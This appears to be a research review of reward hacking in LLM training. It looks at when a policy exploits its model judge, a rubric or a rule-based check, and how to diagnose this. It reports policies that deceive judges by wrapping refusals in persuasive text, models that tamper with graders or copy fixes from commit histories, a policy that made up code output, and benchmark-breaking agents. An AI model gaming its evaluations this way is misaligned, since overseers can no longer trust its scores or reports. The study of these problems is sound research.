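*N* is 1 if the judge credits a criterion that it didn't credit 25 steps earlier, and *J* is 1 if all three panel members reject that criterion. Otherwise they are 0. The criterion's weight is *w*, and the sums cover every criterion for 300 test questions. Suppose the judge newly credits three criteria with weights of 5, 3 and 2, and the whole panel rejects only the one with a weight of 3. The exploitation rate is then 3/(5 + 3 + 2), or 30%.

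| Subject | Training judge | Exploitation rate during training |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine | GPT-4o-mini | Rose from 39% to 65% |
| Science | GPT-4o-mini | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| Medicine | gpt-oss-120b | Stayed between 15% and 21% |
| Science | gpt-oss-120b | Stayed between 19% and 28% |

During the medical run with the weak judge, the share of newly credited weight that went to things the whole panel said were missing rose from about 39% to almost two-thirds. Policies with 14 and 32 billion parameters also started near 39% and rose by about 25 points, so the problem wasn't limited to a small policy.

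As with Zhou's gap, the rise is better evidence of exploitation than the level, because a judge that is inconsistent on borderline criteria will sometimes credit one by chance. But the rise may be only partly due to exploitation. The rate is a share, so it would also go up if the policy stopped making real improvements while the judge kept making the same number of errors.

A separate test suggests that the answers got worse late in training. HealthBench is a set of medical conversations with rubrics written by physicians, and GPT-4.1 used those rubrics to grade the answers. The policy trained with GPT-4o-mini improved from 21.4% to 29.3% by step 200, then fell to 27.7%, losing about a fifth of its gain. The policy trained with gpt-oss-120b reached 31.9% and stayed near that level.

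The comparison still depends on how good the panel is. Mahmoud and colleagues tested its members against medical and science experts on about 3,200 criteria per subject, using macro-F1, an accuracy measure that weights passes and fails equally and is 100 for a perfect grader. The panel's members scored between 79 and 81, while GPT-4o-mini scored 76 in medicine and 75 in science. But gpt-oss-120b scored 80 in both, so it matched the experts about as well as the panel's members did, and the panel may have been wrong when it rejected a criterion that gpt-oss-120b credited. The experts also graded answers from older GPT-4 models, and nobody checked whether the panel agrees with experts on answers from a policy trained for hundreds of steps to satisfy a judge.

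### Three kinds of grading error

The four runs produced 53,447 cases in which the training judge newly credited a criterion and the whole panel rejected it. GPT-5.4 read the graders' explanations and summarised why each error had happened, and Mahmoud and colleagues grouped the summaries into three kinds. The criterion about plasma volume can illustrate all three, though the answers here are invented:

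- **Partial credit for a compound criterion (36.0% of cases).** The answer says that plasma volume increases more than red cell mass but doesn't mention dilution. The judge accepts half of the requirement as the whole.
- **Treating something implied as stated (34.6%).** The answer says that mild anaemia is common in pregnancy. The judge infers that the writer knows about the dilution and gives credit for it.
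- **Imprecise matching (29.4%).** The answer says that pregnancy changes the blood in many ways. The judge sees that the topic is right and doesn't check for the specific claim.

GPT-4o-mini made about seven times as many of these errors as gpt-oss-120b, but the proportions of each kind were almost the same for both judges and changed little during training. A stronger judge of this type therefore makes the same kinds of mistakes less often. That is encouraging for choosing a judge, but less so for using one judge to catch another's errors.

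The panel is expensive to run at every checkpoint, so Mahmoud and colleagues also looked for a warning sign that needs no second judge. They gave the policy the rubric along with each question and had it write ten answers. They then measured how probable the policy found those answers with the rubric in its prompt and without it:

$$\Delta = \text{average of}\ \big[\log p(\text{answer} \mid \text{question}) - \log p(\text{answer} \mid \text{question and rubric})\big]$$

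The logarithms are averaged per token, the small unit of text a model writes in. Δ is usually negative, and it approaches zero as the policy becomes more likely to write, without seeing the rubric, what it would write with the rubric in view. Within each run, Δ closely followed the panel's score, with correlations between 0.91 and 0.97. The two also peaked within 100 steps of each other, so with GPT-4o-mini as the judge, Δ showed roughly when to stop training, while the judge's own reward never did.

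This measure doesn't test whether the rubric's criteria are the right ones, so a policy that gets better at writing to those criteria will improve on it even if they are wrong.

### The same judges without the rubric

In the second comparison, the panel's three models compared the untrained model's answers with those of the model trained on medical questions with gpt-oss-120b. According to the paper's text, the judges preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when they used the rubrics, but preferred the untrained model on 78.4% when they didn't. A table covering the 432 prompts on which both methods produced a winner gives 86% and 82%. On 304 of those prompts, the judges chose the trained model when they used the rubrics and the untrained model when they didn't.

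This reverses the pattern in Zhou's experiments, where a strict check on each answer revealed what the judge had wrongly accepted. Here, scoring each rubric criterion as pass or fail made the results look better than they were, and an overall comparison revealed the decline.

Without the rubric, the judges rated both answers from 1 to 7 on several qualities:

| Quality | Before training | After training | Change |
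|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 | +1.07 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 | −0.85 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 | −2.91 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 | −1.10 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 | −0.15 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 | −1.02 |

The most likely explanation is that the rubrics mostly reward what an answer includes and give little weight to its faults. Mahmoud and colleagues had a language model classify 12,956 criteria from 500 prompts. Criteria that reward the presence of something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a style of writing, carried 90.2% of the weight. Criteria that penalise something undesirable, such as a false statement, carried only 8.6%. It is much easier to list the facts a good answer should contain than every way in which an answer could mislead or ramble.

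After training, the model met 42.5% of the presence criteria by weight, up from 27.6%, while the share it met of the other criteria fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. The gain on presence criteria added 0.902 × 14.9, or about 13.4 points, to the total score. If the trained model had failed all the other criteria, it would have lost only 0.086 × 51.6, or 4.4 points, so its total score would still have risen by about 9 points.

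A policy can meet more of the presence criteria by writing more. The average answer grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters, and for any given prompt, the versions that met more presence criteria tended to be longer and to contain more false claims. The share of claims that were false was almost unrelated to the number of presence criteria met, so longer answers seem to have contained more errors mainly because they made more claims. The judges rated correctness by the number of errors rather than the share, so they penalised these answers, as a patient might reasonably do.

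In the terms used here, this is reward hacking of the rubric rather than exploitation of the judge, because the policy would still have gained reward for bloated answers even if the judge had applied every criterion correctly. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of faulty rewards, draws the same distinction and concludes that a better judge reduces grading errors but doesn't repair a badly specified rubric.

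The results of the four runs fit this conclusion. Without the rubric, the judges' overall rating in medicine fell by 2.26 points after training with GPT-4o-mini as the judge and by 0.95 after training with gpt-oss-120b. In science the declines were 1.65 and 0.31. Training with the better judge prevented much of the decline, but not all. Each configuration ran only once, so some of these differences may be due to chance.

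The judges' preference for the untrained model is also less neutral than "without the rubric" suggests. Their instructions listed the qualities in the table and required them to count false claims and to score a long list with several errors below a shorter, fully accurate answer. That is close to the difference between the two models, and judges with other instructions might have valued completeness more. No doctors compared the answers. The experiment shows clearly that the rubric and the general standard conflict, and the ratings give good reasons to prefer the general standard, but they don't prove that the untrained model would have served patients better.

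The conflict was milder on HealthBench's questions, where the trained model's answers grew by a factor of 1.7 instead of 2.8 and the overall rating fell by only 0.24 points. The smaller decline can't be due to the greater weight that HealthBench's rubrics give to penalties (22.5%), because the model never trained on those rubrics and the judges didn't see them when making these ratings.

### When the policy deceives the reference judge

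Mahmoud and colleagues' first comparison worked because the panel rejected what the weak judge had accepted. Liu and colleagues found that a reference judge can fail too. They used verdicts from gpt-oss-120b, their reference judge, to train smaller Qwen3 models as judges. Some of these judges gave a score from 0 to 9 directly, and others reasoned in writing first. They then trained policies with each judge and used gpt-oss-120b to score the policies' outputs on 1,000 new prompts.

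The reference eventually gave lower scores to all the policies trained with non-reasoning judges. Most reached the top score of 9 from the judge used to train them, while the reference's score rose for a time and then fell. A larger judge delayed the fall but didn't prevent it, even at 14 billion parameters. Giving that judge rubrics that the reference had written didn't help either.

The policies trained with reasoning judges of 4 and 8 billion parameters seemed to do much better. Their scores from the reference judge improved slowly for 700 to 1,000 steps and then rose sharply. Anyone tracking the gap between the two judges would have concluded that reasoning had solved the problem. But when the researchers read the outputs of a Llama-3.1-8B policy trained with the 4-billion-parameter judge, they found that it typically refused the task and surrounded the refusal with text meant to convince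 the judge that refusing was correct. It used this strategy in all of the more than 100 examples they inspected.

The strategy also worked on a judge that had played no part in the experiment, with a format and prompts that differed from those in training. On the creative writing prompts of Arena-Hard-V2, with GPT-4.1 comparing answers in pairs, the 8-billion-parameter policy had a win rate of 89.6% against Gemini 2.0 Flash, above Gemini 2.5 (85.2%) and just below o3 (92.4%). Its win rate on the benchmark's other prompts was lower, at 39.1%, and policies that started from two Qwen models didn't reach the same level. But when Liu and colleagues trained the Llama policy with a pairwise reasoning judge, it scored 90.8% on creative writing and 86.2% on the other prompts, again with deceptive outputs.

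They rewrote the reference's instructions to include rules aimed at this specific pattern, but gpt-oss-120b still failed to detect it. The same model had looked reliable as a training judge in Mahmoud and colleagues' study, where the exploitation rate stayed flat over runs of about 475 steps. Liu and colleagues' policies took far longer to find their strategy. Steps in the two studies don't involve the same amount of training, and scoring against a rubric may be harder to manipulate than giving a general score. Still, a flat exploitation rate over a few hundred steps is weak evidence about what would happen in a longer run.

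The reference gave high scores to the policies trained with reasoning judges because those judges had first learned to imitate its written reasoning. When Liu and colleagues skipped that stage and trained reasoning judges only to match the reference's scores, the gap reappeared, and the policies scored well with the training judge but poorly with the reference. Yet the two versions of the 4-billion-parameter judge agreed with the reference almost equally well on ordinary answers, at 85.9 and 85.1 on a scale where 100 is perfect agreement. A non-reasoning judge with 14 billion parameters agreed slightly more, at 87.8, but the policies trained with it still ended up scoring poorly with the reference.

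A judge trained on the reference's reasoning plausibly acquires its weaknesses along with its strengths. A policy that learns to deceive the trained judge can then deceive the reference as well. The gap may therefore have disappeared because both judges had become vulnerable to the same outputs, not because the policy had become honest. A developer who chooses a training judge because it closely resembles the reference may be making the reference less useful as a check.

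### An exploited bias that a second judge rewards

*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Hao and colleagues, 2026) built a known weakness into the reward, whereas Liu and colleagues had to discover what their policy was doing. An ordinary judge scored each answer against a rubric, and a second judge added a bonus of 0.5 if the answer had a particular feature, such as praise for itself. The gap between the average scores with and without the bonus is therefore half the share of answers that contain the feature, so the researchers could see when a policy began to exploit the weakness.

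In one run, Qwen3-4B trained on prompts that asked it to follow instructions, with a bonus for self-praise. The model exploited the bonus from about step 478. The table compares it with the untrained model and with a model trained without the bonus. IFBench uses rules and Arena-Hard uses a pairwise judge:

| Model | IFBench, strict pass rate | Arena-Hard, win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 31.7% | 10.3% |
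| Trained without the bonus | 33.3% | 8.5% |
| Trained with a bonus for self-praise | 23.7% | 10.5% |

Under the rules, the model that had learned to praise itself scored almost 10 points lower than the ordinarily trained model, yet the pairwise judge slightly preferred it. The researchers suggest that self-praise happened to match the judge's own preferences. The 2-point difference in win rate could also be noise, but even then the judge missed a decline that was obvious under the rules. But when the researchers repeated the experiment with medical prompts, the self-praising model scored lower than the ordinary one on both HealthBench (36.1 against 47.4) and Arena-Hard (8.5 against 10.6).

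### How much a panel adds

A panel should be harder to deceive than a single judge, but only if its members make different mistakes. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, tested three models from different companies (GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5) on 400 pairs of answers from RewardBench. Each judge was right on 91% to 93% of the pairs, but their errors had an average correlation of 0.56. A standard formula converts this into an effective number of independent judges, where *n* is the size of the panel and ρ is the correlation:

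$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\rho} = \frac{3}{1 + 2 \times 0.56} \approx 1.4$$

In this sense, the second and third judges together added less than half a judge's worth of independent evidence. Choosing strong models from different companies made little difference, because their errors were about as correlated as those of three Gemini models. Mixing strong models with small open ones lowered the correlation, but the mixed panel's majority vote was right on 91.5% of pairs, compared with 93.3% for the three strong models alone.

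Some of the shared errors may be mistakes in the benchmark's labels. If a pair is labeled wrong, every judge that evaluates it correctly appears to make the same mistake. This matters most for accurate judges, because they make few other errors.

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) used a more carefully labelled test. Nine models from seven families did tasks such as deciding whether one sentence follows from another, and 100 people had labelled each item. Together, the nine models provided about as much information as two independent judges. When all nine agreed, they matched the human majority 90.9% of the time, compared with the 99.99% expected if their errors had been independent. People disagree about many of these items, so a mismatch isn't always a clear error, but a unanimous verdict was still far less conclusive than it looked.

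Both studies used ordinary answers that no policy had learned to write for a judge. Training can make the problem worse, as Zhou's three-judge panel showed. Agreement between two judges therefore does not exclude exploitation. Disagreement is more useful. When a whole panel rejects what the training judge credited, either the panel or the training judge is wrong, and a person who knows the subject can read the answer to find out which.

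## When is the rule-based check the measure at fault?

In most of the experiments so far, a judge's figure rose above a rule's, and the rule was closer to the truth. But a rule only approximates what the developers want. It can reject correct outputs, accept wrong ones, or leave part of the request untested, and any of these faults can change the gap even if the judge makes no errors.

Suppose that a judge makes no errors, so its pass rate equals the model's true accuracy, *a*. Let *r* be the share of right outputs that the check rejects and *g* the share of wrong outputs that it accepts. The earlier formula for the pass rate of Zhou's judge applies to the check too, so the gap is:

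$$\text{gap} = a - \big[a(1-r) + (1-a)g\big] = ar - (1-a)g$$

False rejections push the gap up and false acceptances push it down. The table shows this for 1,000 invented answers, of which 700 are right:

| Check | Right answers passed | Wrong answers passed | Check's pass rate | Perfect judge's pass rate | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Makes no errors | 700 | 0 | 70.0% | 70% | 0.0 |
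| Rejects 14% of right answers | 602 | 0 | 60.2% | 70% | +9.8 |
| Accepts 20% of wrong answers | 700 | 60 | 76.0% | 70% | −6.0 |
| Does both | 602 | 60 | 66.2% | 70% | +3.8 |

These faults affect win rates less than pass rates, because a fault that lowers both models' pass rates by the same number of points cancels out of the check-implied win rate. If the check wrongly fails model A on 10% of prompts and model B on 4%, A's check-implied win rate is 3 points too low, half the 6-point difference.

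### Correct answers that fail

Suppose the answer key for a math problem gives "3 hours" and a model answers "180 minutes". A program that compares only the text or the number marks this wrong, while a judge that can convert the units accepts it. The judge is right, because the question asked for a duration and 180 minutes is the same duration as 3 hours. If the question had required an answer in hours, the check would have been right.

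*From Accuracy to Robustness* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) tested three widely used programs for checking mathematics. More than 99% of the answers the programs passed were right, but the programs passed only 86% of the right answers on average, and 78% on one of the harder sets of problems. GPT-4o labelled the answers as right or wrong for this test, and it agreed closely with people on 1,000 examples (a kappa of 0.93).

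The programs also missed more correct answers from stronger models, partly because those models solve problems whose answers are harder to match. The gap can therefore grow as a model improves. Even if the check always rejects 14% of correct answers, the gap between it and a perfect judge grows from 7 points to 12.6 as the model's accuracy rises from 50% to 90%. Someone watching only the gap could mistake this improvement for exploitation.

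*TinyV* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2025) provides the best evidence that judges can be right to overrule a check. The researchers collected about 226,000 mathematics answers that a rule-based program had rejected, and had two language models compare them with the answer key. Both models accepted 87,000, or 38.5%. The researchers then read 200 of those accepted answers and found only one wrong. The most common cause of false rejections was ordinary language in the answer or the key, followed by formatting and notation.

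The 38.5% is a share of the rejected answers, so it doesn't mean that the program rejected 38.5% of right answers. If a model gets 900 of 1,000 questions right, and a program rejects 5% of the right answers and all of the wrong ones, then 45 of its 145 rejections, or 31%, are mistakes.

The conditions also favoured the judges. Both judges had the correct answer and only needed to recognise it in another form, they had to agree with each other, and no policy had been trained to deceive them. Judges can do much worse, as in a test that Gupta and Joshi cite on MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems. A rule produced 10.4% false rejections and no false acceptances, while a model judge produced 16.2% false rejections and 33.6% false acceptances.

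Changing how a checker is configured can also greatly change a model's pass rate, and therefore the gap, even when the model and judge stay the same. In another audit that Gupta and Joshi cite, four configurations of common mathematics checkers accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of rewritten answers that were mathematically identical to the key.

### Wrong answers that pass

The median function from earlier fails on lists with an even number of items, but it will pass every test if the tests contain only odd-length lists. A judge that notices the missing case will reject the function. The judge is right again, but this time its disagreement with the tests lowers the gap.

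Weak tests are common in programming benchmarks. Gupta and Joshi report that when researchers expanded the tests of HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, to 80 times their original number, pass rates fell by as much as 28.9%. In an audit of harder tasks, an automated attacker found a patch that was known to be wrong but still passed the tests for 28.5% of the tasks. Added tests can also reject correct programs. On the benchmark MBPP, only about half of the programs that passed the original tests and failed the extended ones were wrong.

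### Requirements that nobody tests

A check can also work as intended and still cover only part of the request. The program for the tax prompt counts paragraphs correctly but would pass a summary with the wrong filing deadline. More tests on the number of paragraphs wouldn't help. If a judge grades the whole request and rejects the summary, the gap falls. In a comparison, where the check scores two passing answers as a tie, the gap can move either way.

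METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, measured how much one popular check leaves out. SWE-bench Verified gives a model an issue reported in a real software project and runs the project's unit tests on the model's patch. METR asked four maintainers from three of the projects to review 296 patches by AI models and decide whether they would merge each one, without telling them who had written it. The maintainers rejected about half of the patches that had passed the tests, even after METR adjusted for inconsistency in their decisions.

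The maintainers would have merged only 68% of a sample of human-written patches that the projects had merged years before, so METR divided the models' merge rate by 68%. The test pass rate was 35 points higher than the merge rate before this adjustment and 24 points higher after it.

Some patches were rejected for poor style or for ignoring the project's conventions, which the tests don't cover. Others were rejected because they broke other code or didn't fix the issue, so the tests were also too weak. The models had one attempt and no feedback, and the newest was Claude Sonnet 4.5, so the figures are weak evidence of what current models could do with a reviewer's comments. METR used people rather than a judge, but a judge that applied the maintainers' standard would have produced the same negative gap.

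### The SWE-bench audits

SWE-bench Verified also rejects correct patches. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 of the benchmark's 500 problems, chosen because OpenAI's model o3 had not solved them consistently in 64 runs. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each problem. They found serious faults in the tests or description of 59.4% of the audited problems.

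In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests required a particular implementation. One problem asked for type hints to be added to the diagrams that a program draws of code. The tests imported a function named `get_annotation`, which the problem never mentioned, so a working solution that used another name failed. In 18.8%, the tests covered features that the description left out. For example, the original patch to a mathematics library fixed three issues, and the benchmark described one of them but tested all three. A further 5.1% had other faults.

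The 59.4% doesn't apply to the whole benchmark, because problems that a strong model often fails are more likely to have unfair tests. If all the other problems are sound, the flawed ones number 82, or 16.4% of the 500. That is still more than the 5% to 10% that Epoch AI, a research organisation, estimated.

METR's maintainers also reviewed patches that had failed the tests, covering 27 issues, and found a wrongly rejected patch for only one issue. This is compatible with OpenAI's result because METR checked whether particular patches were good, while OpenAI checked whether the tests were fair, and a model can write a bad patch for a problem with unfair tests. With only 27 issues, the true share with a wrongly rejected patch could also be as high as about 19%.

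Tests that reject correct solutions can reward memorization. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI had considered almost impossible. In one of them, the tests required a parameter that the description didn't specify, and the model's reasoning showed that it had memorized the parameter from the software's release notes. A competent programmer who hadn't seen the release notes would fail the same tests.

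OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement, then audited it too and withdrew the recommendation. According to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an automated filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks. A review by AI agents, with a researcher making the final decision, classed 200 tasks (27.4%) as broken, and a separate review by engineers classed 249 (34.1%) as broken. OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken. Nobody reviewed the unflagged tasks as closely, so the filter may have missed some faults.

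The audit of SWE-bench Pro found that strict tests and vague prompts make correct work fail, and that tests with low coverage let incomplete work pass. The engineers named low coverage as the main fault in 9.4% of all tasks, compared with 4.1% in the agents' review.

The best pass rate on these tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If about 30% of the tasks are broken, a model could score at most about 70% by solving only the sound ones. So at least 10 points of the 80.3% must come from broken tasks, where a pass may reflect an incomplete fix, a lucky guess or a remembered solution.

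### What the check's errors do in training

When a rule supplies the reward, its errors also affect what the model learns. If the errors are random, a right answer earns an average reward of 1 − *r* and a wrong one earns *g*. The difference between them is what training has to work with:

$$J = (1 - r) - g$$

A check that wrongly rejects 14% of right answers and wrongly accepts 20% of wrong ones has a *J* of 0.66. Training still favours right answers, but about two-thirds as strongly as with a perfect check. If *J* is zero, right and wrong answers pass at the same rate, and if it is below zero, training favours wrong answers.

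Models can learn from very noisy rewards. In one experiment that Gupta and Joshi describe, researchers reversed the rewards on 40% of the questions, which makes *J* only 0.2. Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy on MATH-500 still rose from 4.8% to 72.0%, compared with 75.9% without the reversals. But Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when they reversed only 30%, so the formula doesn't predict every outcome.

Real checks rarely make random errors, and a policy can learn to trigger or avoid errors that are consistent. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026), Egashira, Vero and colleagues added faults to an exact check of sums with decimals. When the check rejected correct answers that used a certain format, the policy stopped using the format and eventually reached about the same accuracy as with the exact check.

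False rejections still waste training prompts in the meantime. Early in Xu and colleagues' training runs, the rule marked every answer wrong for about 50% of the prompts, while the model judges did so for only 35%. The policy learns nothing from a prompt when every answer fails, so the rule wasted about 15% of the prompts.

False acceptances did more damage. Egashira and colleagues made the check accept any answer that contained a chosen word. When the word was "Certainly", the policy began its answers with it and kept solving the sums, but its accuracy reached only 64.3%, according to Gupta and Joshi, compared with 85.6% under the exact check. Once nearly every answer passed, the policy had little left to learn from. When the word was "python", accuracy fell to 0.6%. The policy had learned to write Python code and make up the code's output, which earned the reward but replaced its arithmetic.

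The number of errors a check made before training did not predict the result well. A check that accepted near misses on both sides of the correct answer could do less harm than one that accepted them on only one side, even though it made more errors. Gupta and Joshi similarly conclude that the most important factor is whether the policy can find an error and reproduce it. In one study, for instance, weak tests on MBPP raised the training reward by 8.4 points without changing accuracy on new problems.

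Using a judge to correct a faulty rule can help or harm. Huang and colleagues kept the rule and consulted a small judge only when the rule rejected an answer. This raised the policy's average score on mathematics benchmarks from 55.0 to 57.3. They then trained the judge to verify answers, which made it more accurate on a fixed set, but the policy learned to exploit it. The policy's reward kept rising after it stopped matching the judgments of GPT-4o, which they used as the reference. A judge can therefore correctly overrule a rule on ordinary answers and still be a poor source of reward.

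### When the judge and the check rise together

A policy can also exploit a rule and a judge at once, and a wrong output that both accept adds nothing to the gap between their pass rates. Suppose a policy succeeds on 300 of 1,000 tasks, and the rule and the judge both pass exactly those. It then learns to make 500 of its failures look like successes to both. Each pass rate rises from 30% to 80%, while the true success rate stays at 30% and the gap stays at zero.

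The same can happen with win rates. Against an opponent that always passes 30% of the tasks, the policy's win rate implied by the check rises from 50% to 75%. A judge that accepts the same failures, and calls a tie when the outcomes look equal, will also give it 75%.

Rules can be very easy to exploit. Buntz (2026) reports in *How a Berkeley team broke 8 major AI benchmarks* that researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, built an agent to exploit the software that runs and scores eight benchmarks. The agent scored 100% on five and roughly 100% on a sixth without solving any tasks. It scored 73% on OSWorld, whose rules Wan and colleagues used as the reference in their study.

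The team built the agent for this purpose, so its scores show what is possible on the benchmarks, not how ordinary models get their scores. But ordinary models do sometimes tamper with their graders. Buntz cites a 2025 METR finding that older models such as o3 did so in up to 100% of attempts at certain tasks where they could see the scoring function.

A judge that reads only a forged test report will agree with it, which leaves no gap. If the judge reads everything the agent did, it may notice the tampering and reject the attempt, which makes the gap negative.

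Some shortcuts produce correct output. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis dropped SWE-Bench Pro after finding that some models had copied solutions from the projects' commit histories. A copied fix passes the tests, and a judge that reads only the code has good reason to approve it, but the fix is not evidence that the model can fix bugs.

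A stricter check can sometimes reveal what the first check and a judge both miss. In *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026) gave models descriptions of trains and asked for a rule that explained which ones went east, such as "a train goes east if it carries a red car". The check tested only whether the answer gave the right direction for each train, so a plain list of the eastbound trains passed. GPT-5 sometimes disguised such a list as a rule by writing that a train goes east if it has one of several individually named cars. A judge that looked only at the form of the answer could easily accept the disguised list.

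Helff and colleagues exposed these answers by renaming all the trains and cars and checking the same answer again. A rule about red cars still works after the renaming, but a list of names fails. They then trained two copies of a model, one rewarded by the original check and the other by this stricter one. The difference between the two checks' rewards began to grow partway through training and kept widening for the first copy, but stayed near zero for the second.

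## How can one tell whether a gap means the judge is being exploited?

A gap between a judge and a check can come from exploitation, from better writing that the check ignores, or from faults in the check. To tell these causes apart, developers need to know how the gap changed during training and on which prompts. The argument that a gap shows exploitation has four premises:

1. The check tests what the judge's instructions ask it to assess.
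2. The gap has grown from its value before training.
3. The growth comes from split pairs, where exactly one of the two answers passes the check.
4. A second training run, with the check as the reward, shows no such growth.

If all four premises are true, the judge increasingly prefers policy answers that fail the standard it was supposed to apply over answers that pass, and it does so only when the policy is trained on its verdicts. Exploitation is then the best explanation. Each premise rules out a different alternative explanation, so the argument is weaker if any of them is false.

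### What goes wrong when a premise is false

If the check and the judge's instructions set different standards, the judge can correctly prefer a response that fails the check, such as the clear tax summary that had one paragraph too many. If training teaches the policy to write more summaries like that, the gap grows without any error by the judge. Developers who dislike the result need to change the instructions rather than the judge. Mahmoud and colleagues make the same distinction for rubrics.

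A gap that hasn't grown may reflect only a bias the judge always had. For example, Zhou's judge overstated the policy's accuracy by 51 points before training began. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) describes a test in which the training judge and a stronger judge from another model family both grade the policy's answers every 20 steps. A fixed bias shifts all of a judge's scores by the same amount, so it can't make one judge's scores rise while the other's fall.

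For pass rates this needs a small correction, because a judge with fixed error rates doesn't shift its curve by a constant. With accuracy *a*, false-positive rate *f* and false-negative rate *m*, the earlier formula for the judge's pass rate can be rearranged as:

$$\text{judge's pass rate} = f + a\,(1 - m - f)$$

The gap between a judge's pass rate and the true accuracy can grow even when the judge is no easier to fool. Suppose the judge always accepts 30% of wrong answers and rejects 5% of right ones. If accuracy falls from 60% to 40%, the judge's pass rate falls from 69% to 56%, and the gap grows from 9 points to 16. As long as the error rates stay fixed and the judge accepts right answers more often than wrong ones, its pass rate and accuracy will move in the same direction. If the pass rate rises while accuracy falls, the judge's error rates must have changed.

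The size of the gap before training is also a poor predictor of how much harm training will do. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) trained a policy with 4 billion parameters against several imperfect graders while an exact program scored every output. Some graders, including a model judge, gave the wrong scores but ranked the outputs correctly, and training against them did no harm.

If the growth comes from prompts on which both answers pass, the policy may just be writing better. If it comes from those on which both fail, the policy may have learned to make more convincing mistakes, which would be exploitation. Someone has to read the answers to confirm either explanation.

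Split pairs can also contribute more to the gap without any exploitation, because there are more of them. Suppose the judge wrongly prefers the policy's answer on 30% of the prompts that only the opponent passes. If the number of these prompts rises from 100 to 200 out of 1,000, their contribution to the gap rises from 3 points to 6. The policy has got worse, but the judge's error rate is the same. The judge's error rate within split pairs therefore matters as well as their contribution to the gap.

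Without a control run, it is hard to know whether the judge's verdicts caused the growth. Any long training run can change the length, tone and consistency of a policy's answers, and those changes may affect a judge's verdicts whatever the reward was. Zhou used a run with exact match as the reward to rule this out.

A control run can also be misleading if its policy exploits the check, as Pyatkin and colleagues' policy did when it repeated the required words but left out the flower shop. That would raise the pass rate without improving the answers and lower the gap, so the difference between the two runs would overstate how much the other policy exploited the judge. Developers should compare each run with its own starting point and read some answers from both.

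### Collecting the evidence

The first step is to keep the check out of training. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) gives conditions under which the information available during training isn't enough to distinguish correct responses from hacked ones, which supports keeping a separate source of evidence. The check also shouldn't be used to choose a checkpoint, because if a developer picks the one with the highest pass rate, some of its lead will be due to luck.

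The check needs testing before anyone relies on it. Lyu, Zhao and Qin tested theirs in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*. Their check was a program, hidden from the policy, that graded mathematics answers. They compared its verdicts on 200 responses with a blind review done by hand, and the two agreed on 195. The other five were correct answers that the program marked wrong because the policy had written them outside the required box.

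Next, the developer saves the policy's answers to a fixed set of prompts before training and at every checkpoint, and scores the same answers with both measures. The opponent's answers and the judge's version and instructions must stay the same. Otherwise, a change in the gap may not be caused by a change in the policy.

The developer can then sort the prompts into the four groups used earlier to break down the gap. The invented example below has 1,000 prompts. For simplicity, each group is the same size before and after training, so the check-implied win rate is 50% both times.

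| Result of the check | Prompts | Judge prefers the policy, before | Judge prefers the policy, after | Contribution to gap, before (points) | Contribution to gap, after (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both pass | 400 | 200 (50%) | 220 (55%) | 0.0 | +2.0 |
| Only the policy passes | 200 | 160 (80%) | 180 (90%) | −4.0 | −2.0 |
| Only the opponent passes | 200 | 40 (20%) | 120 (60%) | +4.0 | +12.0 |
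| Both fail | 200 | 100 (50%) | 130 (65%) | 0.0 | +3.0 |
| Total | 1,000 | 500 (50%) | 650 (65%) | 0.0 | +15.0 |

The gap grew by 15 points, and 10 of them came from split pairs. The judge now favours the policy more in every group, so it agrees with the check more often when only the policy passes. This increase in agreement doesn't mean that the judge has become more accurate.

Having the judge also grade each answer on its own, by the check's standard, separates the effect of the format from the effect of the grader. In the example, the judge preferred 120 failing answers to passing ones. Suppose it rejects 75 of them when it sees them alone and accepts the other 45. It can detect the fault in the 75 but gives that fault too little weight in a comparison, as judges did with the assertive answers in Tripathi et al. Grading answers singly might solve that problem. It wouldn't help with the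 other 45, because the judge misses the fault in both formats and probably needs a reference answer or more knowledge.

The developer should then have the judge compare every pair in both orders, and repeat the comparison after removing headings, bold text and lists from both answers. To check the effect of length, the developer can look separately at pairs whose answers are about equally long. If the growth disappears without the formatting, the policy probably learned to win by formatting its answers. If it remains, the policy may have learned something else, such as praising itself. A model that rewrites the answers in a neutral style might also correct their errors, so the developer needs to rerun the check on the rewritten versions.

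### Reading the split pairs

Numbers can show where the judge and the check disagree, but a person has to decide which is right. That person should know the subject and should not be told which answer the policy wrote, which one the judge preferred, or which checkpoint the pair came from. Each disagreement occurs because the judge made an error, the check made an error, or the two applied different criteria.

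Wahi gives examples of a judge error and a check error in *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle*, a report on several months of using judges to improve prompts for contract review and code assessment. In the judge error, a judge gave 4 out of 5 to a code library that contained production passwords and silently discarded every error, and called the error handling defensive. In the check error, a fault in the software that imported the answer key had labelled a contract as compliant although it lacked mandatory tax clauses, so a model that correctly reported the omission scored zero. The clear tax summary in four paragraphs is an example of different criteria, if the judge's instructions asked for the more helpful answer.

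In the invented table, if the reader samples 50 of the 120 pairs in which the judge preferred the policy's failing answer after training and finds that 35 are judge errors, then judge errors account for about 70% of the 12 points, or 8.4 points. The reader also has to check the 40 similar pairs from before training. If 28 of those were judge errors, they accounted for 2.8 points, so judge errors explain about 5.6 points of the growth.

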